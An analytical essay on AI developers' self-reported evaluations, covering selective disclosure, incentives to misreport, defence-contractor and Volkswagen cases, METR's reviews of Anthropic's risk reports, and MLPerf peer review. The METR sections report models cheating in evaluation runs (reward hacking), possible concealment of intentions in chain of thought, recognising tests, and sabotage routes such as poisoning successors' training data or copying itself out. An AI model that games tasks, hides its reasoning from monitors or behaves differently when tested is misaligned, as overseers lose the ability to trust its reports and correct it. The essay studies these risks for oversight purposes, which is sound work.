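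Finally, the argument assumes that buyers agree on what counts as good. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which silence can be the safer choice for firms that are unsure what their audience wants. AI developers have several audiences. A high score for finding software flaws attracts security companies and alarms regulators, so there is no obvious "best" developer to disclose first.

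The theory still explains part of what developers do. Customers expect scores on popular coding benchmarks, can compare them and often try the model themselves, so a missing score looks suspicious. Almost none of this is true of tests of dangerous abilities.

### The best of ten

A short calculation gives the size of the error when a developer publishes only the best of several results. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model's true score, meaning the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions, is 60%. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

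√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer has ten variants, all with a true score of 60% and with independent errors, and publishes the highest result. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 1.54 × 2.2 = 3.4 points too high, at 63.4%. Each of the ten measurements is unbiased, and the error comes entirely from publishing the highest. Dranove and Jin report the same effect in research on credit ratings, where sellers who seek ratings from several agencies and disclose only some of them can bias the published ratings even if every agency's estimate is unbiased.

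On a test of dangerous ability, the lowest score is the most favourable, and the lowest of ten would average 56.6%. If the safety threshold were 57%, a single variant would have about a 9% chance of scoring at or below it by luck. With ten variants, the chance that at least one would do so is about 62%.

These figures are upper estimates for most real cases, because variants usually answer the same 500 questions. If the set happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't increase the gain from picking the highest. When the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the average gain from picking the best is 3.4 × √(1 − ρ) points. With an assumed correlation of 0.75, the gain halves to 1.7 points. The set's difficulty still affects the published score, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

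Now suppose the errors are independent again, but the variants' true scores also vary around 60%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, and the highest averages 64.8%. Half of its 4.8-point lead reflects a real difference and half is luck, so the winner's true score is about 62.4%. The developer has found a better model but overstated how good it is, which is why both sides in the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* were partly right. If the developer then releases an average variant under the winner's score, the whole 4.8 points is error. It could avoid overstating the score by testing the variant it releases once more on fresh questions and publishing that result, whatever it is.

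### When a false report pays

Outright misreporting is a different decision, and economists usually analyse it by comparing the gain with the risk. For a company that cares only about its average financial return, misreporting pays when

G > p × L,

where G is the gain from the false report over the true one, p is the chance of detection, and L is the loss if someone detects it.

Suppose an honest result would delay a developer's release at a cost of $40 million, while misreporting carries a 20% chance of detection and a legal fine of $10 million if detected. The expected fine is only $2 million, so misreporting is more profitable. Better detection alone could not change this, because even a certain $10 million fine is less than the cost of the delay. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make misreporting unprofitable.

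If there were no fine but discovery would cost the developer $600 million in lost business, the expected loss would be $120 million, three times the gain, and the developer would do better to report honestly. But if the chance of detection were only 5%, the expected loss would drop to $30 million, less than the gain. Misreporting is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 6.7%. A company with a valuable reputation therefore has a strong reason to be honest about results that others will probably check, but a much weaker one when nobody else can see the results.

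All of these amounts are invented, and the formula is incomplete. A company that fears ruin may act more cautiously than its average return suggests. But the gain comes at launch, while the loss may come years later, perhaps after the responsible manager has left. The formula also counts only the developer's own losses. If a false report leads to a cyberattack on a hospital, the harm to patients counts only to the extent that a court or the market makes the developer pay for it.

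The condition also suggests that exaggeration should be more common than fabrication. A developer who chooses the most favourable of several defensible settings gains only a little, but is very unlikely to be caught and may face no penalty if the reported statement is literally true.

### Bias without lying

A report can also be too favourable even when everyone who worked on it was trying to be honest. Suppose a team has five methods of eliciting a dangerous skill, and the threshold is a score of 20%. The first method gives 12%, the release is a week away, and the team moves on to another test. If the fourth method would have given 24%, nobody finds out. If the first method had given 24%, the team would probably have spent the week looking for mistakes.

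The same uneven effort can affect scoring. A model might first score 22% on a test of 100 tasks with the same threshold. The team checks the 22 successes, finds that the model copied a leaked answer in three of them, and lowers the score to 19%. Nobody checks the 78 failures, four of which were correct answers that the grader rejected over formatting, so the true score is 23%. The team's corrections were all right, but they left the result on the wrong side of the threshold.

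On tests of ordinary usefulness, by contrast, a developer gains from a high score, so the convenient mistakes are those that raise it. A developer may give its model ten tries and a large token budget on a coding benchmark, then one try and a small budget on a test of weapons knowledge. Readers can check for this mismatch if the system card gives the conditions for both tests.

Deadlines make all of this worse because a further check is most disruptive just before a release. Ambiguous evidence gives people more room to reach the answer they hope for. Anthropic may have been right to class a high score on its manipulation test as inconclusive, but a system card contains many such decisions. If the people making them lean slightly towards release each time, their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Penalties for lying do little to prevent this, since nobody involved believes they are lying.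 It would help more if developers decided in advance how much elicitation to do and checked failures as carefully as successes.

### What discourages misreporting

Reputation works best when customers can discover a problem quickly. Testers noticed the Llama 4 discrepancy soon after launch because anyone could download the released model. Dranove and Jin point out that buyers often can't connect a failure to a defect even after using a product, such as when a driver's brakes wear out early. A bank that suffers an AI-assisted break-in would have at least as much trouble showing that a developer had underestimated its model's hacking ability.

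Later tests by outsiders make inflated results more likely to be detected, particularly on popular benchmarks. They help less with dangerous abilities, because outsiders usually get the version of the model with safeguards on. A developer can also attribute a discrepancy to different test settings, which is usually plausible and sometimes correct.

Legal liability requires a statement definite enough to be proved false. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses model cards, the documents that accompany many downloadable models, and accepts that developers have reason to present their models favourably and disclose selectively. It argues that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain if the model card has to agree with the acceptable-use policy and the licence. That requirement would expose contradictions, but the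 developer normally writes all three documents, so it would not detect information left out of all of them. The paper also recommends third-party audits and warns of "safetywashing", in which an organisation reports metrics that make it look safe without becoming much safer.

Whistleblowers are valuable because they know about evaluation runs that the developer left out of its report. In the United States, the False Claims Act allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf over false claims for government money, and to keep a share of any money recovered. An AI company's employee could use this law if a false safety statement had helped the company obtain payment under a federal contract. The law would not cover a misleading system card unconnected to government funds.

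Companies sometimes publish bad news when silence looks easier, as Anthropic did with the eleven-month gap in its biology filters. Judging how accurate self-reports are in general would require comparing many of them with inspections. Nobody has done that for AI on a large scale, but there is some evidence from defence contractors and carmakers.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Contractors that hold sensitive information known as controlled unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and they score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110. For years the department relied on contractors' own statements and verified them only "in some instances", according to the Federal Register's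 *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

Inspections found worse compliance. Between 2018 and 2023, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) issued five audit reports on contractors' inconsistent implementation of these requirements. GAO traces the certification programme, CMMC, to the 2019 audit.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, which meant the self-score was off by most of the scale. MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant had found that 78% of the required measures were missing, as Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity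 Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* notes, although the settlement does not indicate that anyone had broken in. The company kept an accurate outside assessment private for eleven months, so the government could not use it.

The case began when MORSECORP's head of security sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that the company had used false statements to win contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. If the false score brought in $3 million of profit (an assumed figure) and the only loss was the $4.6 million settlement, misreporting would have been profitable on average at any chance of detection below 65%. The actual chance for a typical contractor is unknown, but settlements are rare. This was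 the ninth cyber-fraud settlement since the Justice Department began its campaign in 2021, and the two largest were about $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025).

The MORSECORP case came to light because somebody sued, so we can't use it to estimate how inaccurate the average self-score is. CMMC might have made such an estimate possible. The department designed it to match the kind of check to the sensitivity of the information.

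| Level | Information held | Requirements | Who assesses | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor | In force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract | Self-assessment in force; private assessment requirement suspended |
| 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors | Requirement suspended |

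*CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reports that outside assessments would have become mandatory for many contractors on 10 November 2026. In July the Department of War stopped that step and told its officials to remove the outside-assessment requirements from new solicitations and, over time, from existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Its main reason was the cost to small companies. The department says that in the meantime it will enforce the underlying standard through self-assessments and selected government inspections.

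Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half favoured the pause and some reform. Many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments, so this is weak evidence about whether the checks were worth having. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made the stronger objection that an assessment captures a single moment, while security changes continuously. The assessors, who also have money at stake, asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. The department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by 27 October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

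The outside checks also had weaknesses. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes an inspector general's audit that found the department had not properly ensured that assessment firms were eligible before authorising them.

Self-scores have meanwhile continued to rise. In a survey of 302 contractors, the average rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026, while the share who were extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance help and benefits if contractors feel unprepared. The higher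 scores may reflect real improvement, and some contractors may have lost confidence because they had learned how strict an assessor would be. Without inspections of the same companies, nobody can tell whether their security improved or their scores were inflated.

Errors are probably harder to detect in AI developers' self-reports than in contractors'. A cybersecurity assessor has a published list of requirements and can see whether a contractor uses, say, multi-factor authentication. An AI evaluator has no agreed list, and the result depends on how well someone elicited the model's ability. The government is also the contractors' customer and can sue over money it paid, while most readers of a system card have no contract with the developer. But leading AI developers are few, rich and technically skilled, whereas many contractors are small manufacturers with little security expertise, and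 some of the bad scores presumably reflect confusion. The cost argument that halted CMMC is therefore much weaker for AI developers, and checking all of them would take far fewer assessors.

### Volkswagen

Carmakers selling in the United States test their own vehicles' emissions and submit the results to the regulator, which repeats some of the tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have confirmed Volkswagen's figures, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and in 2017 it agreed to pay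 $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, in addition to much larger sums for buybacks and compensation. The risk of such losses did not deter the company, perhaps because the people responsible thought detection unlikely.

The closest parallel in AI is evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, but a model could learn to recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing. The developer's self-report would then be honest but wrong, and a threat of punishment would not have prevented the error. The university researchers could also get the cars without Volkswagen's permission and were measuring a gas with a numerical legal limit, two advantages that AI evaluators often lack.

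## Outside review of a developer's risk report

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the nonprofit METR published four peer reviews of Anthropic's arguments on catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote each argument and METR looked for faults in it, rather than building its own case from scratch about how dangerous the models were.

The first two reviews, of reports about sabotage, set the pattern. Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of each report and a draft of its internal review. The team asked questions in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic replied with explanations and more non-public material. METR then sent its objections, Anthropic revised the report, and METR updated its review to match. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before METR published it.

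In the first three reviews, METR gave separate marks for the information Anthropic presented, for Anthropic's reasoning, and for whether METR agreed with the claim. It also graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR graded no objection as critical in these reviews. Because METR marks reasoning and agreement separately, it can report that a claim is probably true but badly supported, and it has done so several times.

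### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations it might take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of Anthropic's systems. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

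The work began on 20 August 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Besides the two drafts, Anthropic shared sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, about Apollo's tests of an early snapshot.

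METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and another was that Anthropic had never seen it underperform on purpose during training. METR also asked whether its access was good enough to elicit roughly the best performance seen inside the company. A developer that wrongly ticks "confirmed" makes a false statement, whereas it could leave the same problem out of a report without making one. The public gets less from the checklist than METR does, because METR could not publish the answers.

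Anthropic had to correct one of those answers, which concerned the model's chain of thought. This is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to omit them and still act on them. A clean chain of thought would then be poor evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The original answer seems to have come from miscommunication inside the company.

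METR's main objection was about the same weakness. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception without writing any of it down, which it considered very unlikely for Opus 4. METR thought that hiding a bad motive might take no planning if training had made it a habit. The model might recognise tests just as easily, so its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was weaker evidence than the company claimed.

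The two organisations also disagreed about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating. During training, Anthropic detected less and less cheating in the model's code and fewer and fewer mentions of cheating in its reasoning, and both fell at the same rate. Anthropic argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating. METR replied that it isn't obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to conceal, so the observation, even if correct, may not show whether the model was doing so.

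METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low and judged the report's evidence rigorous enough overall to support that conclusion. It also accepted Anthropic's redactions, which were small and marked in the text. The only redacted details that mattered to METR's judgement concerned how much Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. Anthropic described these in general terms in the public version, as METR had suggested.

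### Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage

In February 2026 Anthropic made almost the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, saying that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Anthropic shared the five passages it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR drafted the review in two weeks.

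METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because of results from its own tests. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, against five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Such cheating is much less serious than planning a catastrophe, but METR noted that Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour and thought it could have missed worse. METR marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals.

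It also thought Anthropic had done too little to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about long tasks, and it had not trained the model further to find out how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. The company had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, but that Anthropic had done a basic human check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. Together with other details about the scan, this led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its method on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without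 attracting attention. These problems had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at this than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but its confidence came partly from evidence outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities.

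### A conclusion that Anthropic had not shown

METR's next review, in May 2026, found a wider gap between conclusion and evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It extended its conclusion to other fields because it treated AI research as an early warning for them.

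The first step depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees, because recent models had already mastered most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research.

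The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming in an argument that risk is *very low*, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

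The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's opening described it to employees as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small number of participants minor problems. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, which it had seen in its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

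Five of the 16 did not choose the sceptical answer at first. Three considered the replacement likely within three months and two thought it was already possible, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic then contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although some of the other 11 may have misread the question in the opposite direction.

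In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five people in the follow-up had never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR in correspondence. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" in the original survey. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the person believed the model fell short of the threshold. METR proposed saying instead that, after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer, which is accurate.

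METR had already examined this survey in March, when it did not know about the missing answer, and had written that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. Even with two dozen questions and a cooperative developer, the reviewers had accepted a wrong count, which a second review of the same survey corrected.

METR also objected to the reasoning that followed the survey, because Opus 4.6 might speed up AI research enormously even if it could not fully automate it. For example, an AI system might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. That would fall short of full automation but could still bring about the dangers Anthropic was worried about. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would give early warning for fields such as biology. It thought this was probably true, but Anthropic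 had only asserted it.

The marks in METR's updated review show how it kept truth and support apart.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
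| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted Anthropic's premise in the first row and its conclusion in the third, but was unsure about the step between them in the second. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating an important field.

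A calculation with invented numbers shows why this position is consistent. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate that the model can automate research. Because the survey is blunt, suppose it would find no sign of this ability 90% of the time for a model that can't automate research and 60% of the time for a model that can. Such a result multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 0.6/0.9, which lowers the estimate only to about 7%. Now suppose that months of public use would pass without credible reports of automated research 95% of the time if the model can't do it and 10% of the time if it can. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.8%. Without the survey it would have been about 1.2%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from public use.

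Such evidence arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model, because it depends on months of public use. Harm from a model that only the developer's staff use might never become public. The evidence is also a weak guide to the next model. METR limited its verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable models and noted that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's stronger model at the time. If the survey had been good evidence, Anthropic could have repeated it for Mythos Preview before release.

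METR therefore recommended a survey with more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of training algorithms over time.

### The misalignment section of October 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a much longer argument about misalignment, with eight main claims and more than 50 pages before the overall assessment. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed form of misalignment that was present across situations. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other forms of misalignment, and it rated the overall risk as low.

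*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on less material than METR's earlier reviews. The three reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. The reviewers had begun under the older arrangement and did not have that access.

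Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one.

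That last doubt is more serious than a complaint about a weak argument, because a method that would produce a "low" rating whether the risk was low or high gives readers no information about the risk. The reviewers' own reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable, since it depends on the model being unable to carry out a complex plan, which makes it fairly safe even with bad goals. Anthropic would then have to show that the model's goals are good or that its safeguards work, and the reviewers relied least on those parts of the case.

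The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public August report could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. The reviewers could at least tell the public that the withheld evidence was unfavorable. In March, by contrast, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

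METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews, but its reasons changed. In 2025 METR found the report's own evidence sufficient, while by May 2026 it was relying on evidence from elsewhere. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's reports got worse, because the reviews cover different claims and models. It may be harder to make a convincing case for a more capable model.

### Redactions and vetoes

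METR signed a nondisclosure agreement to see confidential material, so Anthropic had a legitimate reason to read the first three reviews before publication. From March 2026, Anthropic could also block a review's publication entirely, a right that went beyond protecting secrets.

| Review | Anthropic's rights before publication | Effect on the published review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Publication review, informally understood to cover only confidential information | No changes |
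| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction right and publication veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | Redaction right and publication veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Redaction right and publication veto | No redactions or changed conclusions; minor changes after feedback |

Anthropic let METR publish severe criticism in May and October, which is good evidence that it did not use the veto to protect its image in those cases. Still, readers see only the reviews that a developer allowed, and even an unused veto gives reviewers a reason to soften a harsh draft, because the developer could block it. METR reported no such pressure, but readers can't check this from the published text.

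In March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous. If METR had then published nothing, outsiders would have known that a finding existed, which is one of the conditions for treating silence as bad news.

METR wrote in March that it wanted to move towards publication reviews that cover only redactions. The developer could still veto publication of the October review, although METR expected different terms in future. METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks of several companies' internal use of AI. The participants had no right to approve the industry-level publication. Redactions can still hide a great deal. For example, the public could read the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October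 2026* (2026), but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What Anthropic changed, and what came too late

Anthropic often revised its text in response to METR. An earlier version of the pilot review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic also suggested steps to reduce training pressure on the chain of thought in future models, as METR had recommended.

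METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its Opus 4.6 review after Anthropic revised the report. One significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of misalignment almost entirely in reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful actions, although misalignment could also arise in other stages. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly explained which abilities a model would need for sabotage. In May, METR removed its objection about the missing survey answer from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Readers can compare the original and updated reviews, and METR recommends the originals, which show the quality of Anthropic's work before outsiders helped to fix it.

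Recommendations for new measurements took longer to have an effect. In October 2025 METR asked Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance, to find ways to put an upper bound on their ability to do very long tasks, and to test whether they could tell an evaluation from real use. Less than four months later Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report, and METR objected to weaknesses in all three areas. Four months is a short time to develop new tests. A review that begins with a nearly finished report will mostly change its wording, because a paragraph can be rewritten in an afternoon.

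OpenAI brought in outsiders earlier for gpt-oss, its models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. METR reviewed and commented on the testing method before OpenAI had finished the work. At that stage, a reviewer who thinks the elicitation is too weak can ask for a stronger attempt, and the developer can still run it and report the result. Early review is especially valuable for a downloadable model, because the developer can't recall copies that other people already have. METR published a summary of its review on 23 October 2025, five days before its review of Anthropic's pilot report.

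Reviewers who comment only on the plan haven't seen the results, so they can't vouch for the conclusion the developer draws from them. They may also be slower to find fault with a test they helped design. A developer could get the benefits of both early and late review by having one group comment on the method before the tests and another examine the finished argument. In Anthropic's survey, anyone who read the questions in advance could have pointed out that "<50%" was too coarse, and adding another option would have been easy.

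### What reviewers take on trust

METR could not confirm some of the facts its conclusions depended on. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though it received some explanation of the method. The estimates mattered because a modest increase makes a sudden jump in dangerous abilities less likely.

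METR tried to check Anthropic's answers to its 2025 checklist against what employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR wanted to interview people who had not seen the company's answers and so could not simply repeat them. It had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account did not substantially contradict Anthropic's, which is mildly reassuring, but one person would know little about most of a large company's training and testing. A developer with something to hide would also have had time to influence who came forward.

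When METR published the pilot review, it said it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could answer every question accurately and still leave out a failed experiment that the reviewers had no reason to ask about. The problems with SHADE-Arena became known because Anthropic volunteered them.

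A reviewer's expertise also limits what a review can cover. METR said in May that it lacked expertise in fields such as chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not closely examine whether AI research would give early warning for them. It also did not review the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who heard only that METR had reviewed the report might assume that the review included those sections. Who chooses and pays the reviewer matters as well, since a developer under pressure could look for a lenient one.

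Even an expert reviewer with honest evidence may find few claims to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

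METR's reviews support her point, since many of the objections are that a claim is too vague to check. Anthropic could fix some of this without new science. In the pilot review, METR asked it to identify the critical evidence, meaning each piece that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Reviewers could then focus their limited time and questions on those pieces.

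## Peer review at benchmarks, conferences and journals

METR often objected that Anthropic's claims were too vague to check. Companies that make AI hardware have a simpler job when they compare the speed of their machines, and many of them use MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry body MLCommons. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. Separate tests cover inference, which means running a trained model. MLCommons describes the training tests as peer-reviewed, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), and the reviewers are the companies competing for the best scores.

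### How MLPerf's rivals inspect each other

Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, working groups begin choosing tests about 28 weeks before the submission deadline, and the code for each test becomes final four weeks before it. In the closed division, a company's program must be equivalent to a shared reference version, so that a better time reflects a faster system and not an easier task. Programs in the open division may differ from the reference.

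Each company submits its code, a description of its hardware and software, the scripts that run the test, and the logs. The files are encrypted until the deadline so that nobody can adjust a submission after seeing a competitor's. Half an hour after the deadline, the chair sends submitters a summary of all the results. Submitters can then inspect one another's results and code, but the public cannot.

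MLPerf requires each company that submits results to review at least one competitor. It ranks the submitters by number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so the two with the most results review each other. A pair could agree to review each other leniently, but that would achieve little while everyone else can read the same code.

MLPerf reviewers have a week to file objections. An objection must cite the offending lines of code, the rule they break and, where relevant, the lines of the reference version that they fail to match. The accused company can accept the objection and start on a fix. If it doesn't, the rules require a committee of submitters and MLPerf officials to seek "grudging consensus". If the committee can't reach it, the submitters vote. Each company has one vote and may use it on its own case. The rationale given in the rules is a "balance of interests", since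 the company's competitors also vote. If the vote is tied and no neutral official can or will settle it, a random number generator decides the outcome.

When the committee upholds an objection, the company has a few days to correct its code. If the committee rejects the correction, it can ask the company to move the result to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may waive mistakes that change performance by less than 2%, as long as the company corrects them in later rounds. Any submitter can withdraw results until the third week, and MLCommons publishes the remaining results in the fourth. A member can still challenge a published result if correcting it would cut the score by more than 5%.

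Reading the code can't show that it produced the submitted logs, so MLPerf also has audits for the inference tests. According to the October 2022 version of Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, the auditor signs a nondisclosure agreement, connects to the machine remotely and compares its hardware and software with the company's description. The auditor then chooses which tests to rerun, and the new results should be within about 2% of the originals. To check whether the software has stored the answers in advance, the company makes a small change to the model, such as removing a layer, and runs the test again. A system that runs the model properly should be about as fast as before but much less accurate. If the answers are still good, they probably didn't come from the model. These audits add independent validation to MLPerf's peer review.

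### Why this works for speed

A chipmaker can lose sales if a competitor's inflated score goes unchallenged, so it has a strong reason to read thousands of lines of the competitor's code. Its engineers also know which shortcuts to look for, because they have just spent months trying to make the same test run faster.

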